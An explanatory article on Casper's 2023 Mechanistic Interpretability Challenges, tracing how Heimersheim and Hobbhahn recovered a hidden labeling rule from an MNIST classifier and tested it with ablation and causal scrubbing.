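# The 2023 Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges: Recovering Hidden Labeling Rules from Trained Networks

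## What the two challenges released and what counted as a solution

The Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges are two puzzles about small neural networks that Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published in February 2023. For each puzzle, Casper wrote a rule that gives every input a label of 0 or 1, trained a network on those labels, and released the network without the rule. One network labels pictures of handwritten digits, and the other labels pairs of whole numbers. To win, a solver had to identify the rule and explain how the network computes its labels. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn did both for the image network in early May 2023. Later that month they also explained how the number network works, but argued that recovering its rule from the network would be intractable.

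Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe mechanistic interpretability as the attempt to understand a neural network by reverse-engineering its internal computations. Circuit analysis is the part of this work that explains a network through its weights and internal activations (both defined below). The alternative is behavioral probing, in which a researcher only chooses inputs and looks at the outputs. The difference matters to Casper because some faults, such as trojans, may not show in the outputs. A trojan is a hidden behavior that only a particular trigger sets off, and Casper argues in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023) that testing from the outside would almost never catch it.

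The planted rule is the secret function that produced a network's training labels. It is one sentence in the image puzzle and a short program in the number puzzle. The planted rule gives the true labels, and the trained network gives the model labels. These differ on a few percent of inputs because neither network learned its rule perfectly. Agreement is the share of inputs on which two labelings match, so an agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing which two labelings it compares. If a guessed rule and the true labels each agree with the model labels on 96% of inputs, the guess could agree with the true labels on anywhere from 92% of inputs (if the two sets of mismatches don't overlap) to 100% (if they are the same set).

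### What a researcher can look at inside a network

A neural network turns an input into an output by a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by; training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The activations are the intermediate results, and they change with each input. A neuron is one unit of this calculation. It multiplies each number that reaches it by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (its bias), and applies a simple nonlinear step to the total. One common step, ReLU, replaces a negative total with zero, so that the neuron's activation is

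a = max(0, w · x + b)

where x is the list of incoming numbers, w the neuron's weights and b its bias.

Both of Casper's networks finish by scoring the possible labels, and the higher score wins. Researchers call these scores logits. The logit difference is the score for label 1 minus the score for label 0, so its sign decides the label. In the image network each score is a weighted sum of the same 200 activations, which makes the difference a weighted sum as well:

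logit difference = Σ (wᵢ₁ − wᵢ₀) · aᵢ + constant

Here aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, and wᵢ₁ and wᵢ₀ are its weights toward label 1 and label 0. The bracket is a single number that gives the direction and strength of that neuron's effect on the answer. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, began their work on the image network with this shortcut, which lets a researcher trace the output back one layer without guesswork.

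Going further back is harder, because 200 activations per image are too many to take in by eye. Principal component analysis (PCA) helps by treating the 200 activations for each image as the coordinates of a point. It finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining spread, and so on. The first two directions give a flat plot that a person can read. Keeping all 200 directions loses no information, because PCA only rotates and shifts the axes. However, PCA finds the directions in which activations vary, and a layer's activations can vary a great deal without affecting the label.

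Ablation tests whether a network depends on a particular activation. The researcher replaces the activation with another value and counts how many labels change. The replacement can be zero, the activation's average or lowest value over the whole dataset, or its value on a different input, which is called resampling. If the labels stay the same, the network did not depend on that activation for those inputs. The choice of replacement matters because a value that never occurs in normal operation can disturb the later layers for reasons unrelated to what the researcher is testing, a problem that the solvers of Casper's puzzles encountered.

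### The image classifier

The image puzzle uses MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Casper made up a nonlinear rule that labels roughly half the images 0 and the rest 1, and trained a small convolutional network on 50,000 images to predict these labels instead of the digits. A convolutional layer slides small filters across a picture. Imperial College London's *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs)*, a teaching demonstration that also uses MNIST, describes these filters as detectors for features such as edges and shapes, and pooling layers as a way to shrink the picture while keeping the important information. Casper's network ends in a layer of 200 neurons that feeds the two label scores.

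Casper gave four hints. The first three were that the labels are binary, that the network reaches 95.58% accuracy on the test set, and that the planted rule can be stated in one sentence of plain words. The fourth was a picture of a handwritten 1 from the MNIST collection (the clue image), which Casper said might help. The planted rule uses this image as the template it compares other images with, and Casper later regretted giving it away.

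Solvers had the network and the images but not the true labels, so they could check a candidate rule only by running it over MNIST and comparing the results with the model labels. The network's test accuracy was 95.58%, so even the exact planted rule would disagree with the model labels on the 442 of 10,000 test images that the network got wrong. A slightly wrong rule could easily score about as well, so solvers could not tell from agreement alone whether the last few percent came from the network's errors or from an error in their guess. A candidate that agreed with the network on more than 95.58% of the test images would describe the network better than the planted rule does.

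### The transformer

The number puzzle uses a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, its units of input, and predicts the next one. Tokens in a language model are words or parts of words, but in Casper's transformer they are whole numbers. Every sequence has three tokens: x, y, and a third that never changes. The network then predicts a 0 or a 1.

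Each input to the transformer is two integers from 0 to 112, followed by a constant third token, 113. Casper described the integers as ranging from 0 to 113, which is off by one. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn give the correct range and identify the constant token in the transformer half of *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*. The vocabulary has 114 tokens, and there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Casper trained the network on half of these pairs and held back the rest for testing.

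The calculation runs in four steps, and only the third position in the sequence matters, since the network gives its answer there.

1. The embedding turns each token into a list of 128 numbers, a vector, and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The vector at each position is the start of its residual stream, a running total to which every later layer adds something. At the third position this starting vector is the same for every input, because the token there is always 113.
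2. Attention moves information between positions. The layer has eight heads. For each input, a head spreads a total weight of 1 over the three positions, transforms the vector at each position with a fixed matrix, and adds the weighted mix to the third position's stream. Everything the answer can depend on, both x and y, has to arrive by this route.
3. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a layer of 1,024 neurons. Each neuron reads the stream, applies ReLU, and adds a multiple of some fixed vector back to the stream.
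4. The unembedding reads a score for each candidate token from the finished stream, and the scores for tokens 0 and 1 give the logit difference.

In symbols, with e₁, e₂ and e₃ for the starting vectors at the three positions, m for a head's attention weights and V for its matrix:

r_mid = e₃ + Σ over heads h of (m_h1 V_h e₁ + m_h2 V_h e₂ + m_h3 V_h e₃)

r_post = r_mid + W_out · ReLU(W_in · r_mid + b) + c

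logit difference = (u₁ − u₀) · r_post

The subscripts of r mark the stream after attention and after the MLP. W_in and W_out are the MLP's weights, b and c are its biases, and u₁ and u₀ are the unembedding vectors for the two answers. The equations are complete because the network has no LayerNorm, the rescaling step that most language models insert between layers, and no biases in its attention matrices or unembedding.

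In the first equation, the attention weights m depend on the tokens, and they are the only place before the MLP where x and y can affect each other. If the weights were constants, r_mid would be a fixed vector plus a term that depends only on x and a term that depends only on y. How much the network relies on varying its attention is an empirical question that ablation can answer. *From Zero to (Mechanistic) Interpretability* (2025), a beginner's tutorial, includes a basic ablation on another tiny transformer, which needs both its attention and its MLP to solve a nonlinear problem, though the same may not be true of Casper's network.

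Much of the training code came from Neel Nanda. Filan (2023) introduced him on a podcast that month as a former Anthropic researcher who now worked independently and produced resources for the field. Nanda had studied a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and had worked out the method it used. The network was an example of grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later, with further training, settles on a general method. Casper kept this setting but replaced modular addition with a task of his own.

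Casper gave three hints. The first was that the labels are binary, and the second was that the network trained on half the pairs and reaches 97.27% accuracy on the other half. The third was a picture of the true labels and the model's labels side by side, each as a grid with one dot per pair. He pointed out that the network's mistakes all lie near the curved parts of the boundary between the two labels.

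The picture in this hint shows the correct answer and the network's answer for every one of the transformer's 12,769 possible inputs, so testing the network on more inputs would reveal nothing new about its behavior. In the image puzzle, solvers see only a sample of the network's behavior, because a 784-pixel image can vary in more ways than anyone could list. A commenter asked Casper what the network was for if the picture already contained the full labeling. Casper replied that the goal was to find the program that explains the labels, and that by "labeling function" he had meant the program. A table of 12,769 zeros and ones that perfectly reproduced the true labels would therefore not have counted as a solution.

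### How many pairs the transformer gets wrong

The 97.27% in Casper's hint differs from the figure that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn use, because they ran the network on all 12,769 pairs and found that it labels 98.6% of them correctly. They report that they learned, after submitting their solution, that Casper had reached his number by assuming the network makes no mistakes on the pairs it trained on.

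The arithmetic supports this. If every mistake falls in the test half, the error rate there is twice the rate on the full grid. With 174 mistakes, the full-grid error rate is 174 / 12,769 = 1.363%, so the test half has an error rate of 2.73% and an accuracy of 97.27%. No other number of mistakes gives that accuracy, since 173 would give 97.29% and 175 would give 97.26%.

A commenter on Casper's announcement tested the network and got different results, 99.7% on the training pairs and 97.5% on the test pairs. Each half has about 6,385 pairs, so the two accounts can be compared.

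| Account | Mistakes, training half | Mistakes, test half | Total | Accuracy, full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect training accuracy, 97.27% on test pairs | 0 | 174 | 174 | 98.6% |
| Commenter's measurement, 99.7% and 97.5% | about 19 | about 160 | about 179 | 98.6% |

The commenter rounded to one decimal place, so the total could be anywhere between about 172 and 185. The accounts therefore agree on the number of mistakes and disagree only on where they fall. The commenter's version seems more likely, since Casper replied that he had never promised perfect training accuracy and did not believe the networks had it. The train-test split hardly matters for explaining the network, and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, who did not have it, quote accuracy on the full grid throughout.

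### Why Casper hid the rules

Casper posted the puzzles as part of a series of essays on interpretability. The preceding essay accused researchers of picking problems they already knew how to solve. His examples included curve detectors in image networks, attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, and Nanda's work on modular addition. He argued that a person could guess each mechanism before examining the network. The researchers also had not explained how they chose their tasks, so readers could not know how many less convenient tasks they had tried and dropped.

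Casper's sharpest example concerned how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences in which Mary and John visit a store, John hands some milk to somebody, and the model has to supply the missing name, "Mary". Earlier research had found a three-step mechanism in which the model collects the names so far, drops any that appear twice, and outputs the one that remains. Casper wrote a sentence in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, and Bob then gives a pair to someone. The mechanism would pick Alice, the only name that appears once, but GPT-2 small correctly picks Charlie. The mechanism may well be right for the original kind of sentence, but the model can evidently do more than the mechanism explains, and the choice of sentences had hidden this.

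Casper later called such work "streetlight interpretability", after the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. When the rule is hidden, the people explaining the network don't choose the task. Casper wrote in February that, to the best of his knowledge, a solution would be the first mechanistic explanation of a network on a task that the explainers had not picked. By June he had softened this to one of the first clear examples.

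The puzzles only partly answer Casper's own complaint, and he was fairly open about it. Casper, not the solvers, chose the task, and he picked small networks and rules short enough to write down. He had also argued that a problem a simple program can solve is no job for a neural network, and his planted rules are simple programs. The puzzles are harder than the work he criticized because the solver has to find the program without knowing it in advance. He called them toy problems from the start and claimed mainly that an approach that fails on networks this small is unlikely to play a major role in AI safety. Success would show much less, since the same methods might not work on networks many thousands of times larger.

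### What a winning entry needed

The prize for each puzzle went to the first person to send Casper both the program that generated the labels and a justified mechanistic explanation of the network. He suggested submitting a computational notebook. When a commenter asked whether solvers could use older tools such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output, Casper said they could use any tool. They could even find the rule without looking inside the network, then use it to help find the mechanism. But the solution had to explain the mechanism and give sufficient evidence for it. Casper, and possibly Nanda, would make the final decision on whether a solution counted.

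These terms require solvers to find the rule and understand the network, but either can be done without the other. Someone could find the rule by trial and error without learning anything about the network, or understand the network completely without knowing the rule if the network never learned it. Casper anticipated the complaint that solvers have no fair chance of finding the planted rule in a network that has not converged on it, and replied, "This is kind of the point though." He wrote that the networks engineers work with in practice do not usually learn short, elegant programs, so a test that supplied only networks that had done so would reward methods that fail on other networks.

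The worry was reasonable for the transformer. Its MLP alone has 2 × 128 × 1,024 = 262,144 weights, and it trained on about 6,385 labels, so it had ample room to store the answers without learning a rule. Its high accuracy on unseen pairs rules out pure rote learning, but a network can also get unseen pairs right by giving them the label of their neighbors on the grid, which works everywhere except near a boundary. Both this method and a slightly inaccurate version of the real program would produce mistakes clustered along the boundary, so the picture in the hint could not show which one the transformer had learned.

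Casper promised the winners praise on Twitter, help with writing up the solution, and money for charity. In February he said he would give $500 per puzzle and Nanda would give $250, for a total of $1,500 across the two puzzles. Casper's *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* lists the same total but gives Nanda's share as $500 per puzzle, so the shares are probably swapped in one of the two posts. The money went to AI Safety Support at the winners' request.

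### From February to the summer of 2023

The puzzles had gone unsolved for about two months when Heimersheim and Hobbhahn tried them at an Alignment Jam, a weekend hackathon that Apart Research ran in mid-April. They submitted an early version of the image solution when the hackathon closed, and Heimersheim added more tests afterwards. They describe themselves as "somewhat experienced researchers" and estimate that they needed about 24 working hours per puzzle to find the essentials, plus a couple more days of Heimersheim's time for tests and writing. This estimate leaves out people who gave up. Casper reports that several others who tried one or both puzzles told him they were stuck, and that he had expected the puzzles to go unsolved for longer.

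The image solution was posted on 9 May 2023 and the transformer solution on 25 May, according to the index of hackathon posts in LessWrong's *Alignment Jam*. Casper had confirmed the image rule from a preview. He also accepted the transformer solution, with a qualification because it did not include the program. Both planted rules were public by the time he published his retrospective in June.

Later that summer, an independent analyst argued in *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* that the transformer does contain a coherent algorithm and that its attention does something interesting. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had doubted both claims. Unlike the winners, the analyst knew the planted rule while working. Casper added the analysis to the challenges' GitHub page and offered another $500 to a charity of the analyst's choice.

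## Finding the rule inside the image classifier

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn worked backwards from the network's output. They looked for a pattern in the last hidden layer, worked out which kinds of image produced it, and then searched for a formula on the pixels that would give the same labels. The process was probably less direct than the write-up suggests. In the transformer half of *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, they warn that their solution descriptions are "optimized with hindsight" and leave out wrong turns. The image half includes a few failures, which help show how much each step contributed. The accompanying notebook reproduces all the results without a GPU and needs about 13 GB of memory.

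### The last layer and the V-shaped plot

The image half of *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* lists the layers of the network. An image first passes through two convolutional blocks. Each block consists of a convolutional layer, ReLU, dropout (which sets random activations to zero during training so that the network doesn't lean too heavily on any of them) and pooling. Two fully connected layers follow, in which every neuron reads every number from the layer before:

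784 pixels → two convolutional blocks → 400 numbers → 200 neurons → 2 label scores

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first reduced the output to the logit difference, which leaves one weight for each of the 200 neurons. These weights define a direction in activation space, and an image whose activations lie further along it has a larger logit difference. This step doesn't explain which images activate which neurons.

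Heimersheim and Hobbhahn recorded the layer's 200 activations for every image and used PCA to plot the images in two dimensions. The two directions captured roughly 90% of the variation, so the layer's behavior was much simpler than its 200 neurons would allow. The points formed a V, and coloring them by the model's label showed that the images labeled 0 were all near the corner, while those labeled 1 were further out along both arms.

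The horizontal axis of this plot is the first PCA direction, which gives an image's position along the V. The corner is at about −2, with the left arm below that value and the right arm above it. The vertical axis is the second PCA direction, which roughly gives the distance from the corner, so low values go with label 0 and high values with label 1.

The plot showed that the network represents the label 1 images as two different groups, one on each arm, with the label 0 images in between. This would be hard to see from the labels alone. The coloring also confirmed that the directions PCA found mattered for the labels.

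The PCA axes cut across the arms, so Heimersheim and Hobbhahn fitted a line to each arm with a "quick & dirty" linear regression, which gave them one new direction per arm in the space of the 200 activations. They also drew the logit difference on the plot as an arrow, which lined up with the vertical axis. They describe the arrow as pointing down to the corner, where the label 0 images are. An arrow for label 1 minus label 0 should point up, so they probably plotted it with the opposite sign.

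### What the two arms respond to

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn next had to find out what determined which arm an image fell on. They used feature visualization, which generates an artificial image that activates a chosen part of the network as strongly as possible. The usual method starts with a random image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to raise the activation. They first applied it to the logit difference, the two PCA directions and the two arm directions, but the resulting images were hard to interpret.

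They then generated one image for each of the 200 neurons, and these were clearer. Most of the recognizable images showed either a shape like a handwritten 1 or the same kind of shape with the colors reversed.

This still left the question of whether these neurons had anything to do with the V. A PCA direction is a list of 200 numbers, one per neuron, so Heimersheim and Hobbhahn could check which neurons it relied on. Both directions relied mostly on a small set of neurons, and these were the ones whose images looked like a 1 or a reversed 1. The signs showed which arm each neuron belonged to:

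- Neurons with a positive number in both directions push an image up and to the right, along the right arm. Their visualizations looked like a 1, with some stripes.
- Neurons with a negative number in the first direction and a positive number in the second push an image up and to the left, along the left arm. Their visualizations looked like a reversed 1, which the solvers call an "anti-1".

In their final account, 48 neurons detect the 1, 31 detect the reversed 1, and the other 121 have no effect on the labels.

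Heimersheim and Hobbhahn credit Kola Ayonrinde with noticing that every one of these neurons with a significant effect pushes the answer toward label 1. They call this atypical, because a network with two labels would usually have neurons for each. It suggested to them that label 0 is the default label, which the network gives when neither group of neurons is active enough. This fits the V, in which the label 0 images are at the corner.

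They now had a rough idea that the network was measuring how much an image resembled a 1. But MNIST contains thousands of handwritten 1s, and the visualizations were too crude to show whether the network was comparing images with a specific 1. They ran the clue image through the network and marked its position on the plot, where it was the furthest image out on the right arm.

The next step was to look up the furthest image on the left arm, number 22,752. It was a handwritten 0 and did not help to find the rule. A solver who relied on it might have guessed that the network separates 1s from 0s, or that the rule has a second template in the shape of a 0.

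Heimersheim and Hobbhahn then returned to the visualizations of the left-arm neurons, which looked like a 1 with the colors reversed, and made such an image by inverting the clue. MNIST digits are bright strokes on a black background. If the clue's pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), subtracting each from 1 gives a black stroke on a white background. No MNIST image looks like this, so they could not have found it by searching the dataset. They ran the inverted image through the network and reported that it matched the direction of the left arm "perfectly".

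### Fitting a formula

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had a good guess about the two arms, but they still needed a formula to label any image. They found one through what they describe as a bit of trial and error. For each candidate, they computed a score for every image and checked it in two ways.

The first check was a histogram of the scores, colored by model label. A good score would separate the two labels with little overlap. The second check was a scatter plot of the scores against the first PCA direction. A good score would give a tight curve, because it would closely predict an image's position along the V.

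The second check, against the PCA direction, was more useful for improving a candidate. A label only indicates which side of a boundary an image is on, so two rather different scores can produce nearly the same labels. The PCA direction gives every image a number, including those far from any boundary, so a small improvement in the formula makes the plot tighter. However, this check measures how well a formula matches the network's internal activations, which need not follow the planted rule exactly. The histogram was closer to what the challenge asked for. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also show both plots for an earlier idea that did worse on each check.

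The score that did best uses the dot product, which multiplies two images pixel by pixel and adds up the results. The solvers took the dot product of the input with the clue image and subtracted the dot product of the input with the reversed clue image:

Σ image × clue − Σ image × (1 − clue) = 2 Σ image × (clue − 0.5)

The sums run over all 784 pixels. The factor of 2 changes nothing except the scale, so they dropped it. The labels then depend on two thresholds:

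score = Σ image × (clue − 0.5)

label 0 if −17,305 < score < −7,762, and label 1 otherwise

These thresholds depend on the pixel scale. If the pixels of both images ran from 0 to 1, the score could never fall below −392 (784 × −0.5). The solvers' input images must therefore use a larger scale, presumably MNIST's original 0 to 255. Anyone who reuses the thresholds on rescaled images has to rescale the thresholds too.

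| Score | Number of images | Label | Place on the V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above −7,762 (most like the clue image) | about 17,000 | 1 | right arm |
| Between the thresholds | about 29,000 | 0 | corner |
| Below −17,305 (most like the reversed clue image) | about 14,000 | 1 | left arm |

The counts add up to 60,000, the size of the MNIST training set. About 52% of the images get label 1, which is consistent with Casper's statement that the planted rule labels roughly half the images 1. The opening summary of *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* mistakenly says that an image gets class 0 if the difference between the two similarities is large, and class 0 otherwise. The rest of the summary makes clear that the first should be class 1.

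The rule's labels agree with the model's 96.2% of the time. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not expect a simple rule to do much better, given the network's own errors. Casper confirmed that they had found the right rule, although the planted rule measures the distance between an image and the clue image, while theirs uses a dot product.

### What the formula explains about the earlier steps

Splitting the score into two parts makes it easier to see what the rule measures:

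score = Σ image × clue − ½ Σ image

The first part is the amount of brightness on the stroke of the clue image. The second part subtracts half of the image's total brightness. An image can therefore score high either because most of its brightness is on the stroke or because it has very little brightness. A completely black image scores 0, which is above −7,762, so it gets label 1 along with the images that look like a 1. "Similarity to a 1" describes most of the images in that group well, but it isn't exactly what the formula computes.

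An image needs a lot of brightness outside the stroke to score low. This probably explains why the extreme image on the left arm was a 0. A large, thick 0 is bright around the center and dark in the middle, where a 1 would be. It was probably the closest MNIST image to a 1 with light and dark reversed, even though the rule doesn't refer to zeros.

The reversed clue image's position on the left arm is only weak evidence that the network looks for a dark 1 in particular, because the formula would also give a plain white image a very low score. If the clue image had only black (0) and white (1) pixels and its stroke covered 100 of the 784, the reversed clue image would score −342 and a plain white image would score −292, which is also far below the lower threshold. The visualizations of the left-arm neurons are better evidence, because they showed the reversed shape before the solvers had tried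 the reversed image.

Finally, the formula accounts for the V. The rule gives label 1 at both ends of a single scale. If the last layer received only the score itself, it could not apply this rule, since multiplying one number by a weight and adding a constant gives a result that changes sign at most once. The layer before it has to split the scale into two parts. Two ReLU neurons would be enough in principle:

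right = max(0, score + 7,762)

left = max(0, −17,305 − score)

For an image that looks like the clue, "right" is positive and "left" is zero. For an image at the other end, "right" is zero and "left" is positive, and for an image in the middle both are zero. Plotted with these two numbers as coordinates, the images lie along two lines that meet at a corner. PCA rotates the plot so that the greatest spread is horizontal, which turns the two lines into a V. The last layer then only needs to add the two numbers and compare the total with a threshold. The real network spreads each of the two jobs over dozens of neurons, and its boundaries are less sharp, but the plot has the same shape.

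### Which steps needed the inside of the network

Most of the search was circuit analysis, and only one step was purely behavioral probing.

| Step | What the solvers used | Kind of method |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the output to the logit difference | Weights of the last layer | Circuit analysis |
| Plot the images with PCA | Activations of the 200 neurons | Circuit analysis |
| Generate an image for each neuron | Activations of single neurons | Circuit analysis |
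| Place the clue image and its reverse on the plot | Activations for images they chose | Circuit analysis |
| Compare candidate scores with the first PCA direction | Activations of the 200 neurons | Circuit analysis |
| Compare candidate scores with the model labels | Labels only | Behavioral probing |

The division is less clean than the table suggests. To place the clue image on the plot, the solvers chose an input and observed the network's response, much as in a behavioral probe, except that they observed a hidden layer instead of the output. The only weights they interpreted directly as numbers in their search were the 400 in the last layer. The layer before it has 400 × 200 = 80,000 weights, and the convolutional blocks have more. Feature visualization depends on all of these weights, because it runs artificial images through them, but it does not show how they work together. The solvers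 found out what the 200 neurons respond to and how the network turns their activations into a label, but not how the convolutional layers compute something close to a dot product with the clue image.

Casper reports that the hint allowed one person to find the planted rule just by playing with the model, without any circuit analysis. That person had the rule but not the mechanism, which the prize also required. Casper does not describe how they found it, but a solver who guesses that the clue image is a template can score every image by its similarity to that image, plot the scores against the model labels, and see a band of 0s with 1s on either side. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn used the same histogram at the end.

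Another analyst, who later studied the transformer, recalls in the comments on *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge 2* having guessed that one of the two classes contained digits that slant slightly from top left to bottom right. The rule does favor a stroke in a particular position, but a slant describes at most one arm of the V, and label 1 covers both. The analyst became extremely confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn were right after reading only the first paragraph of their summary.

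Casper regrets the hint but is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have solved the puzzle without it. Nobody can test this now, but their results support him. Their visualizations had already shown shapes like a 1 and a reversed 1 before they put the clue image on the plot. They also looked up the furthest image on the left arm, an obvious follow-up, and doing the same on the right arm would have led them to the clue image, which is in the dataset and was the furthest image out. They would still have had to guess that this image was the template and not just an unusually clear 1, but they could have checked that guess with the plot of scores against the first PCA direction.

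## Testing the image rule against the network and the planted rule

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's formula agreed with the network on 96.2% of images, but a formula can give the same labels as a network while computing them differently. Their account of the mechanism divided the neurons into 48 clue detectors, 31 reverse detectors and 121 with no effect. To test it, they changed the activations of these neurons and counted how many labels changed.

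### Switching the detectors off

If the claim is right, removing the network's 48 clue detectors should stop it from giving label 1 to images that resemble the clue image, without changing how it labels other images. Removing its 31 reverse detectors should cause errors only on images at the other end of the scale.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn started with zero ablation. They expected it to work because a neuron that detects a particular pattern should be silent when the pattern is absent. However, setting the reverse detectors to zero moved almost all images to label 1. To find out why, they split the logit difference into the amounts that the two groups contribute, a technique called direct logit attribution:

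logit difference = D_clue + D_reverse + constant

Each D is the sum of (wᵢ₁ − wᵢ₀) · aᵢ over the neurons in that group. When an image does not resemble the reversed clue, D_reverse is negative instead of zero. Suppose, for illustration, that this value is −4 and the constant is +2. An image that triggers neither group then has a logit difference of −2 and gets label 0. Setting the reverse detectors to zero removes the −4, so the logit difference rises to +2 and the same image gets label 1.

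The negative resting value is hard to reconcile with the published description of the network. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* lists a ReLU between the 200 neurons and the two label scores, which would keep every activation at zero or above. Every neuron with a significant effect pushes toward label 1, so with that ReLU in place, setting some of them to zero could only move images toward label 0. The solvers saw images move toward label 1 instead, which suggests that the list is wrong and the network has no ReLU there. The bend in the V-shaped plot would then come from the ReLUs in the convolutional blocks. The solvers' later tests do not depend on whether this ReLU exists.

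Heimersheim and Hobbhahn next replaced each activation with the neuron's lowest value in the dataset, which is close to its resting value. The results matched their prediction. On images closer to the reversed clue, ablating the reverse detectors reduced the share of unchanged labels to about 50%, while ablating the clue detectors had almost no effect. On images closer to the clue itself, the results were the other way around. Ablating both groups reduced the share to about 50% on both kinds of image.

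The network is almost certainly not guessing, although the solvers describe 50% as random chance. Lowering the activation of a neuron that pushes toward label 1 can only lower the logit difference, so labels can only change from 1 to 0. If the network output 0 for every image, the share of unchanged labels would equal the share of images that originally had label 0.

That share is close to half. If the formula's 29,000 images with label 0 divide evenly between the two sides, each side has 14,500 of them, plus about 14,000 images with label 1 on the reversed side and about 17,000 on the clue side. A network that always answers 0 would then preserve 51% of the labels on the reversed side and 46% on the clue side. The fall to about 50% therefore means that nearly every image with label 1 on that side lost its label. This supports the solvers' claim more strongly than random guessing would, because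 random guessing would suggest that the ablation had broken the network.

Minimum ablation sets all 48 clue detectors to their individual minimums at once, which may not happen on any real image. The combined value could therefore be lower than the group's true resting value, which would push images toward label 0 more strongly than the absence of a detection does. The test also shows only that the network needs these neurons to answer 1, not that they respond to the score in the solvers' formula.

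### Causal scrubbing

After the hackathon, Heimersheim added a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). The method takes an explanation of a network, replaces all the activations that the explanation implies should not matter with activations from other inputs at the same time, and measures how well the network still performs. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes it as an algorithm for evaluating hypotheses about what information each part of a model holds and how the model combines it.

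The zero ablation illustrates why the replacements come from real inputs. Someone who says that a neuron doesn't matter for an image usually means that its activation carries no information about the label, not that the network would work equally well without the neuron. Redwood Research argues that replacing the activation with one from a random other input tests the first claim directly. The neuron keeps its usual range of values, including any resting value that later layers rely on, but its value no longer depends on the image.

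For the image network, the procedure has five steps:

1. Take an image and compute its score, Σ image × (clue − 0.5).
2. Use the two thresholds to find out whether the image belongs to the left arm of the V (below −17,305), the corner, or the right arm (above −7,762).
3. For each group of neurons, choose replacement images that the explanation treats as equivalent to this one.
4. Put the replacement activations into all 200 neurons and let the last layer compute a label.
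5. Compare the label with the one the network originally gave.

The third step contains the actual hypothesis. The table shows where the replacement activations come from.

| Neurons | Image on the left arm | Image in the corner | Image on the right arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 clue detectors | Any image from the left arm or corner | Any image from the left arm or corner | An image with a similar score |
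| 31 reverse detectors | An image with a similar score | Any image from the corner or right arm | Any image from the corner or right arm |
| 121 other neurons | Any image | Any image | Any image |

An image with a score of −5,000 is on the right arm. Its clue detectors receive activations from another image that scores about −5,000. Its reverse detectors receive activations from an image in the corner or on the right arm, where they should be inactive, and the other 121 neurons receive activations from any image. The last layer then receives a mixture of activations from different images. If the explanation is right, the label should still be 1.

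Allowing swaps between inputs with "a similar score" departs from the original method, which permits a swap only when the explanation gives both inputs exactly the same value. Redwood Research lists the exact-match requirement as a limitation, because a test of a continuous quantity should also allow swaps between inputs with approximately equal values. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn therefore set a tolerance and varied it from a 0.01% to a 10% deviation in the score.

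The network kept 93% to 94% of its labels under these swaps, and the figure fell below 93% only when the tolerance exceeded 1%. The tightest tolerances are the least informative. If the percentage refers to the score, 0.01% of a score of −7,762 is less than one unit, so there can be very few images to choose from, and those few might produce almost identical responses. The result is convincing mainly because it barely changes as the tolerance grows from 0.01% to 1%.

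### How to read 93% to 94%

If all 200 activations came from one image chosen at random, about 50% of labels would stay the same, since about half the images have each label. So the explanation accounts for most of what the network does on this dataset. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that roughly 6% of the model's behavior was incompatible with their hypothesis.

Most of this 6% can come from the formula instead of the account of the neurons. The formula disagrees with the network on 3.8% of images, and causal scrubbing counts such disagreements twice. An image that the formula puts in the corner but the network labels 1 will usually lose its label, because it receives activations from images that mostly get label 0. An ordinary corner image can also lose its label if its replacement happens to be one of the exceptions. Suppose that scrubbing simply gave each image the model label of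 a random image that the formula puts in the same class. The label would survive if the formula is right about both images or wrong about both:

0.962² + 0.038² ≈ 0.927

This rough calculation gives 92.7%, slightly below the solvers' measurement. The two numbers need not agree exactly, because the real procedure mixes activations from several images and matches scores on the arms. Still, dividing the neurons into groups of 48, 31 and 121 seems to add little error beyond the formula's own.

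The figure is not comparable with the results in the original article. Redwood Research scrubbed a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced and recovered between 72% and 88% of its performance, with the lowest figure for the most detailed explanation. Those percentages are based on loss, which depends on the network's confidence in each answer. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn counted labels, and an image far from a boundary can keep its label even if its logit difference changes a lot. Their explanation also covers only one layer, and the scrubbing did not test how the convolutional blocks compute the score. One of the method's developers later commented on the article that they were confused about how to interpret the numbers causal scrubbing produces.

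All the swaps in the scrubbing test should leave the label unchanged. A commenter on Redwood Research's article noted that a related line of work at Stanford also makes swaps that should change the output, and checks that it changes as predicted. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) has since extended that work into a general theory for mechanistic interpretability. Here, such a test would mean taking an image from the corner, replacing the activations of the image network's 48 clue detectors with those from an image that resembles the clue, and checking that the label changes from 0 to 1. The solvers do not report this test, and their minimum ablation covers only the change from 1 to 0.

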